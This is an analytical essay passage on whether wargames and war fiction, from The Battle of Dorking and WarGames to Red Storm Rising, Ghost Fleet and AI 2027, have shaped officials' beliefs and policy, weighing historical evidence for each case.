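This is a good defence of using games to find problems that people can then check by other means. Intelligence Rising's players often tried to negotiate a settlement in the last minutes and usually failed, so real diplomats have a reason to prepare proposals early. After the CSIS game, an official could check whether the companies that move military cargo have working backups. Both precautions would make sense even if China was played unrealistically.

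The organisers sometimes go beyond these uses. The Montreal session is meant to build "the most plausible branch of the future we can". Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that he wanted to show Intelligence Rising to members of the Trump administration so that they would see the need for coordination on AI development. In their paper, he, Avin and colleagues also advise governments to examine nationalising AI companies early. These ideas may be sensible, but a game cannot show that governments should try nationalisation when the designers decide how well nationalisation works.

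CSIS makes the bolder claim that its exercise demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. Red Kraken was trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, so its attacks should resemble past ones. But there was no real Chinese decision to compare with the agent's, so the exercise couldn't show whether it would choose as Chinese leaders would in a new crisis. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an attempt to test the idea, in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-powered adversary in a fictional Arctic crisis. However, a simulated adversary that convinces Western officers might still behave differently from the real one.

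The distinction will matter more if Congress follows CSIS's advice to test the relevant parts of bills against such an agent while drafting them. A bill could do well in that test because it would work against China, or because the agent repeats operations that American investigators have already documented.

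## Earlier war fiction and the officials who read it

A story could take years to affect a government, but an experiment or tabletop exercise usually ends within a day. Historians can trace these slower effects, and for some older stories they have diaries, committee papers and records of phone calls. Nobody outside government yet has such records for AI 2027. The best-documented cases come from Britain before the First World War and from Ronald Reagan's White House.

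### Invasion and spy stories in Britain

In May 1871, a few months after Prussia and its German allies had defeated France, *Blackwood's Magazine* published an anonymous story called *The Battle of Dorking*. Its author, George Chesney, was an army engineer who thought Britain's defences were dangerously weak. In the story, German-speaking invaders destroy the British fleet with secret weapons, land in England and defeat a disorganised force of volunteers near Dorking, south of London. The story was a great success, and British writers kept writing invasion stories until 1914.

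The prime minister, William Gladstone, criticised The Battle of Dorking in a speech in September 1871 and warned his audience against alarmism. There is no sign that the story changed his mind, and his war minister, Edward Cardwell, was already reforming the army. Germany had an excellent army in 1871, but its navy was far too small to get it past the British fleet. Chesney relied on secret weapons to get his invaders across the sea, much as AI 2027 relies on a theft to bring DeepCent within two months of OpenBrain.

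William Le Queux, a journalist and bestselling novelist, had more effect. The *Daily Mail* serialised his novel *The Invasion of 1910* in 1906. Lord Roberts, a former commander-in-chief who wanted compulsory military training, helped plan the fictional German campaign. The newspaper's owner then rerouted the invaders through towns where he could sell more copies. Roberts did not get compulsory training before the war, and an official inquiry in 1908 again concluded that the navy could prevent a large invasion.

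Le Queux also claimed that thousands of German agents were living in Britain, and in 1909 he published a novel about them, *Spies of the Kaiser*. That year James Edmonds, who ran counter-espionage at the War Office and knew Le Queux, told a government sub-committee that suspected cases of German spying had risen from five in 1907 to 47 in 1908. Christopher Andrew, who wrote the authorised history of MI5, traces much of Edmonds's evidence to alarmed members of the public and to Le Queux himself. One member of the sub-committee, Lord Esher, was scornful of Edmonds, but the others concluded that Germany had an extensive spy network in Britain. On their advice the government set up the Secret Service Bureau, the forerunner of MI5 and MI6, in October 1909.

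The bureau also grew out of a panic in Britain over German battleships in early 1909. The Admiralty wanted better information about German shipyards, and gathering it became part of the new bureau's work. The German navy had only a few agents in British ports, and Le Queux's hidden army of spies did not exist. Fiction that was mostly wrong about the enemy had still helped create a bureau that proved useful against the real agents.

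### A president asks about hackers

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager looking for computer games breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later he described the plot to cabinet members and congressmen at the White House, according to The Loop's *An oral history of how the movie ‘Wargames’ inspired Ronald Reagan’s cybersecurity* (2020). He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen.

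Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that the problem was "much worse than you think". An extract from Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* on the Barnes & Noble website describes the memos, working groups and studies that followed. After fifteen months they led to a confidential directive, NSDD-145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) calls it the first White House policy directive on hacking.

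*WarGames* comes closest to passing the three-part test of exposure, changed belief and cause. Reagan saw the film and asked a question that surprised his advisers, and the answer prompted work on the directive. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* ranks this among the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. But New America relies on Kaplan, as do most other accounts, so they do not confirm one another.

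The warning in *WarGames* was not new. According to FindLaw, a small group of scientists had worried about computer security since the first days of the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and American spies were already exploiting similar weaknesses in Russia and China. One of the scientists, Willis Ware of RAND, had advised the film's writers. Through *WarGames*, an expert warning reached a president who had apparently not heard it before.

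Vessey could find out within a week whether *WarGames* was right, because the computers were American and nobody had to guess what Soviet leaders wanted. The film is therefore a poor precedent for stories about a rival's intentions, although people who write such stories like to cite it. Max Harms used it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction* to introduce his own novel about China and AGI. He writes that Reagan ordered a full national security review after the film, but in Kaplan's account the president asked one question and the answer led to the review.

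### Reagan's diary and *The Day After*

Later in 1983 the television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a small Kansas town after a nuclear war. Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Many histories credit the film with inspiring his later efforts to reduce and abolish nuclear weapons. Griffin (2018) argues in *The Good Guys Win*, a doctoral dissertation on Reagan's use of fiction, that these histories greatly overstate the film's importance.

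The diary supports Griffin. Reagan's first reaction was that America must do all it could to have a deterrent, which was already his policy. He also called the film "anti-nuke propaganda" and wanted his administration to take over its message. The White House asked ABC to have the secretary of state, George Shultz, appear after the broadcast. Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, in March, months before he saw the film. He had opposed nuclear weapons since at least December 1945, when he was still an actor and planned to lead an antinuclear rally, but his studio, Warner Bros, stopped him.

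*The Day the Earth Stood Still*, in which an alien warns humanity to give up war, came out in 1951, six years after the planned rally. It can therefore only have strengthened Reagan's beliefs about nuclear weapons, though Griffin says it helped to inspire them. When Reagan first met Mikhail Gorbachev, in 1985, he asked what the Soviet Union would do if aliens invaded. Colin Powell, later Reagan's national security adviser, thought the film had given Reagan the idea.

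### Tom Clancy and the Reykjavik summit

Tom Clancy was selling insurance when he wrote his first thriller, *The Hunt for Red October*. Reagan praised it and invited him to the White House in March 1985. When Reagan heard that Clancy's next book would be about a third world war, he asked who won, and Clancy told him "the good guys".

In that book, *Red Storm Rising*, a terrorist attack on a refinery leaves the Soviet Union desperate for oil. Its leaders decide to seize Iran's oil fields, and to destroy NATO first so that it can't stop them. They invade West Germany, but NATO wins with better technology and without using nuclear weapons. The commander of the Soviet army supports a coup rather than use Soviet nuclear weapons. Reagan read the novel soon after it came out in August 1986, and said it had prepared him for his summit with Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October.

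At the summit the two leaders discussed eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years, but the talks failed over SDI. Margaret Thatcher telephoned Reagan the next day. She feared that without nuclear weapons Western Europe would be at the mercy of larger Soviet armies. Reagan thought America could find a strategy to deal with that, and he "strongly commended" *Red Storm Rising* to her. SBS quotes a note of the call by her adviser Charles Powell, according to which Reagan said the book gave "an excellent picture" of Soviet intentions and strategy. Thatcher did not know the novel, and an adviser had to explain the reference. Griffin found that her officials restricted circulation of Powell's note because other readers might conclude that the president had a limited grasp of strategy.

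Powell's note is strong evidence that Reagan had read a war novel and treated it as information about a real enemy. It is less reliable on what Reagan had offered Gorbachev. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (2015) says the British and American records of the call cannot be reconciled on that point.

The note cannot show what Reagan believed before he read the book. Griffin argues that the novel made Reagan confident that NATO could defend Europe without nuclear weapons. Few people around him shared that confidence, and the Joint Chiefs unanimously told him such a defense would take at least a decade and tens of billions of dollars. But Reagan had other reasons for optimism. The Joint Chiefs had also concluded that American forces were much readier for war in 1985 than in 1980, and Griffin himself says Clancy's fiction and the administration's policy papers were so alike that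 Reagan could treat them as nearly interchangeable.

Reagan's response to another novel makes it more likely that he chose the story that suited him. In June 1984 he listed *The Third World War: August 1985*, by the retired British general John Hackett, among the books he was reading. It also ended in a NATO victory and a Soviet coup, but it included a limited nuclear exchange. Reagan never mentioned the book publicly again. Griffin puts this down partly to Clancy's better storytelling and partly to Reagan's disgust at the reasoning behind nuclear deterrence. Hackett originally had the Soviet Union win, but he changed the ending after colleagues persuaded him that publishing that version would do more harm than good.

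Reagan's confidence did not decide American policy either. In November 1986 he issued a directive repeating his wish to eliminate ballistic missiles and asked the Pentagon how to manage without them. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, replied that military planning would not change.

Clancy was right about Soviet technology. A 1987 CIA report found that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, still had more weapons than NATO but was mostly making small improvements to old designs. Clancy's account of Soviet decisions was much more doubtful. No Soviet leader invaded Western Europe, and some Warsaw Pact plans made public after the Cold War assumed heavy use of nuclear weapons. He invented the general who refuses to use them, the detail that best suited Reagan, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

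### Fiction as a substitute for experience

Daniel and Musgrave (2017), in *Synthetic experiences*, propose an explanation for cases like this. They argue that people absorbed in a story process it somewhat as if they had witnessed the events, rather than simply discarding the fiction and keeping the facts. The resulting "synthetic experience" later affects their judgement as a memory would, and can even displace facts they have learned elsewhere. Few officials have lived through a world war or a superpower crisis, so they may have little real experience to weigh against it.

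Politicians cited Tom Clancy's novels as evidence as well as entertainment. An extract in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018) describes how Senator Dan Quayle used *Red Storm Rising* to argue for anti-satellite weapons. A congressman who wanted to support American shipping said that the novel probably had more impact than "all the charts and graphs we could pull together". Quayle later said that people read Clancy's novels "as the real thing", according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Fiction for a future war*. But Quayle and the congressman were both promoting a policy at the time, so their remarks show that they thought the novel would persuade others, but not whether it had persuaded them.

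Other scholars criticised the theory in a symposium, *Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019). David Sylvan objected that people may have read Clancy because they already agreed with him. He also pointed out that people who play video games for hours almost never come to think the real world works like the game. Valerie Hudson asked how anyone could isolate the effect of one story on an official who has absorbed hundreds, many of them contradictory. She added that a story helps to persuade colleagues only if they know it too. Thatcher's puzzlement over *Red Storm Rising* is an example.

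Kathleen Brennan thought Clancy was too easy a choice, because everyone already knew that conservatives in government loved his books. Daniel and Musgrave replied that they had deliberately chosen a hard case, because sceptics would least expect novels to matter at the highest levels of government. Both sides have a point, since a president is unlikely to take strategic advice from a thriller, but Reagan was more likely to than most.

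Daniel and Musgrave do not know whether fiction can create a convincing experience of an unfamiliar political system, or whether Americans are convinced only by politics that resembles their own. If Americans need that resemblance, they will find foreign leaders most believable when those leaders think like Americans. The Chinese leaders in AI 2027 reach many of the same conclusions as the White House, which may make them more persuasive without making them more accurate.

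Griffin thinks that stories helped Reagan sympathise with people living under communism and imagine an end to the Cold War. He also thinks that Reagan's narrow reading reinforced stereotypes about Latin America, South Africa and the Middle East, and contributed to policies that caused great suffering there. He recommends that policymakers read more fiction, from more varied sources.

### Novels about a war with China

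Military institutions have treated fiction as a planning tool since 2015. That year, August Cole and P. W. Singer published *Ghost Fleet*, a novel about a war between America and China. They also coined the term "fictional intelligence", or FICINT, for research-based stories that anticipate future conflicts, and founded Useful Fiction, a company that helps clients use storytelling to bring about change. In *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (2024), the political scientist James Johnson reports that the method has gained considerable support among policymakers. Its advocates say that it challenges assumptions and prepares people for surprises, but that it does not make predictions.

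In *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, Mark Jacobsen reviewed *Ghost Fleet* and two later novels for Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education. Jacobsen, an air force colonel who teaches officers to think about the future, values such books but found that they share serious faults.

| Novel | How the war starts | How it portrays China | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
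| *Ghost Fleet* (2015) | China sinks much of the US Pacific fleet and occupies Hawaii | A vaguely described "Directorate" has replaced the Communist Party | An American electromagnetic gun destroys a decisive target |
| *2034* (2021) | Cyberattacks hit US ships in the South China Sea and a US fighter in Iran | Its worldwide plan runs with hardly a hitch, then its leaders miscalculate, as the Americans do | Another country steps in after nuclear escalation |
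| *White Sun War* (2023) | China lands an army on Taiwan in 2028 | Its leaders worry about opinion at home and political deadlines | America uses powerful technology it had held back |

*Ghost Fleet* removes the Communist Party and so avoids the question of what the party wants. Jacobsen calls its invasion of Hawaii outlandish and complains that it hardly mentions the danger of nuclear war. He considers *White Sun War* the most realistic of the three novels, but says that all of them centre on America and give cyberweapons almost magical powers. None has a sensible strategic reason for the war. He attributes this to reality rather than to a lack of imagination, since such a war would be a catastrophe with no clear end. Mick Ryan, the retired Australian general who wrote *White Sun War*, warns against inferring that Chinese leaders would also struggle to find a good reason to start one. He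 points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which many people had thought would be delusional.

Numerous commanders asked their subordinates to read *Ghost Fleet*, so its exposure is easier to establish than its effect on policy. According to Johnson, American think tanks used the novel to argue for speeding up President Obama's "pivot" to Asia. But Obama had announced the pivot in 2011, four years before the book appeared, so the novel gave people who already wanted the policy another way to argue for it. Daniel and Musgrave suggest that *Ghost Fleet* may play a role like that of *The Battle of Dorking*, which sold very well but did not sway the prime minister.

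Johnson's article also shows how fictional intelligence can go wrong in academic work. He warns that stories about future war are hard to disprove and tend to repeat views of China already held in Washington, then writes two of his own. In the first, a Taiwanese patrol boat sinks a Chinese drone vessel at 6.30 one morning in 2030. Within 90 minutes, AI advisers in Beijing and Washington have each interpreted the other side's precautions as preparations for attack, and the American system is recommending a nuclear strike.

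The scenario clearly illustrates how machines might leave leaders too little time to think. Johnson says he wants to illustrate and test assumptions rather than prove anything. Yet he concludes that his article "finds support" for the theory that small conflicts between nuclear powers can escalate by accident. He wrote the escalation himself, so it cannot support the theory.

### When fiction mattered

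| Fiction | Did officials know it? | Did it change their beliefs? | Other causes of the policy | Was its picture right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Battle of Dorking* | Yes, Gladstone attacked it | No sign of it | Army reform had already begun | No, Germany lacked the ships |
| Le Queux's spy stories | Yes | Probably, through reports from the public | Naval rivalry with Germany | Mostly wrong |
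| *WarGames* | Yes | Yes, it raised a new question for Reagan | Older expert warnings | Right about weak security |
| *The Day After* | Yes, Reagan's diary | It upset him but confirmed his policy | Reagan's views since 1945 | It concerned the effects of war, not an enemy's aims |
| *Red Storm Rising* | Yes, the Thatcher call | It probably strengthened them | The American military build-up | Right about technology, doubtful about intentions |
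| *Ghost Fleet* | Yes, commanders assigned it | Nobody has measured it | A pivot announced in 2011 | Untested, and implausible on China's aims |

Fiction had the most influence when a receptive reader already had a related worry and was in a position to act. Gladstone had the power to act but was not worried. Edmonds was, and his post let him raise his concern with ministers. Reagan liked to think in stories, had feared nuclear war for decades and could make a general answer his questions. Even he got further with computer security, which few people opposed, than with abolishing nuclear weapons, which alarmed his own government and his allies. Vance also had a relevant worry and held high office when he read AI 2027, but no archive yet shows whether it led him to act.

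These cases do not show how often fiction influences officials, because historians mostly write about the books people remember. Hundreds of invasion stories appeared in Britain before 1914, and few left any trace in government papers.

The stories were more reliable about weaknesses on the reader's own side than about an enemy's intentions. Officials who read AI 2027 can check its security warnings, as Vessey did with *WarGames*, by asking American laboratories whether an insider could copy their model weights. They have no comparable way to check whether a Chinese leader will decide to nationalise AI research.
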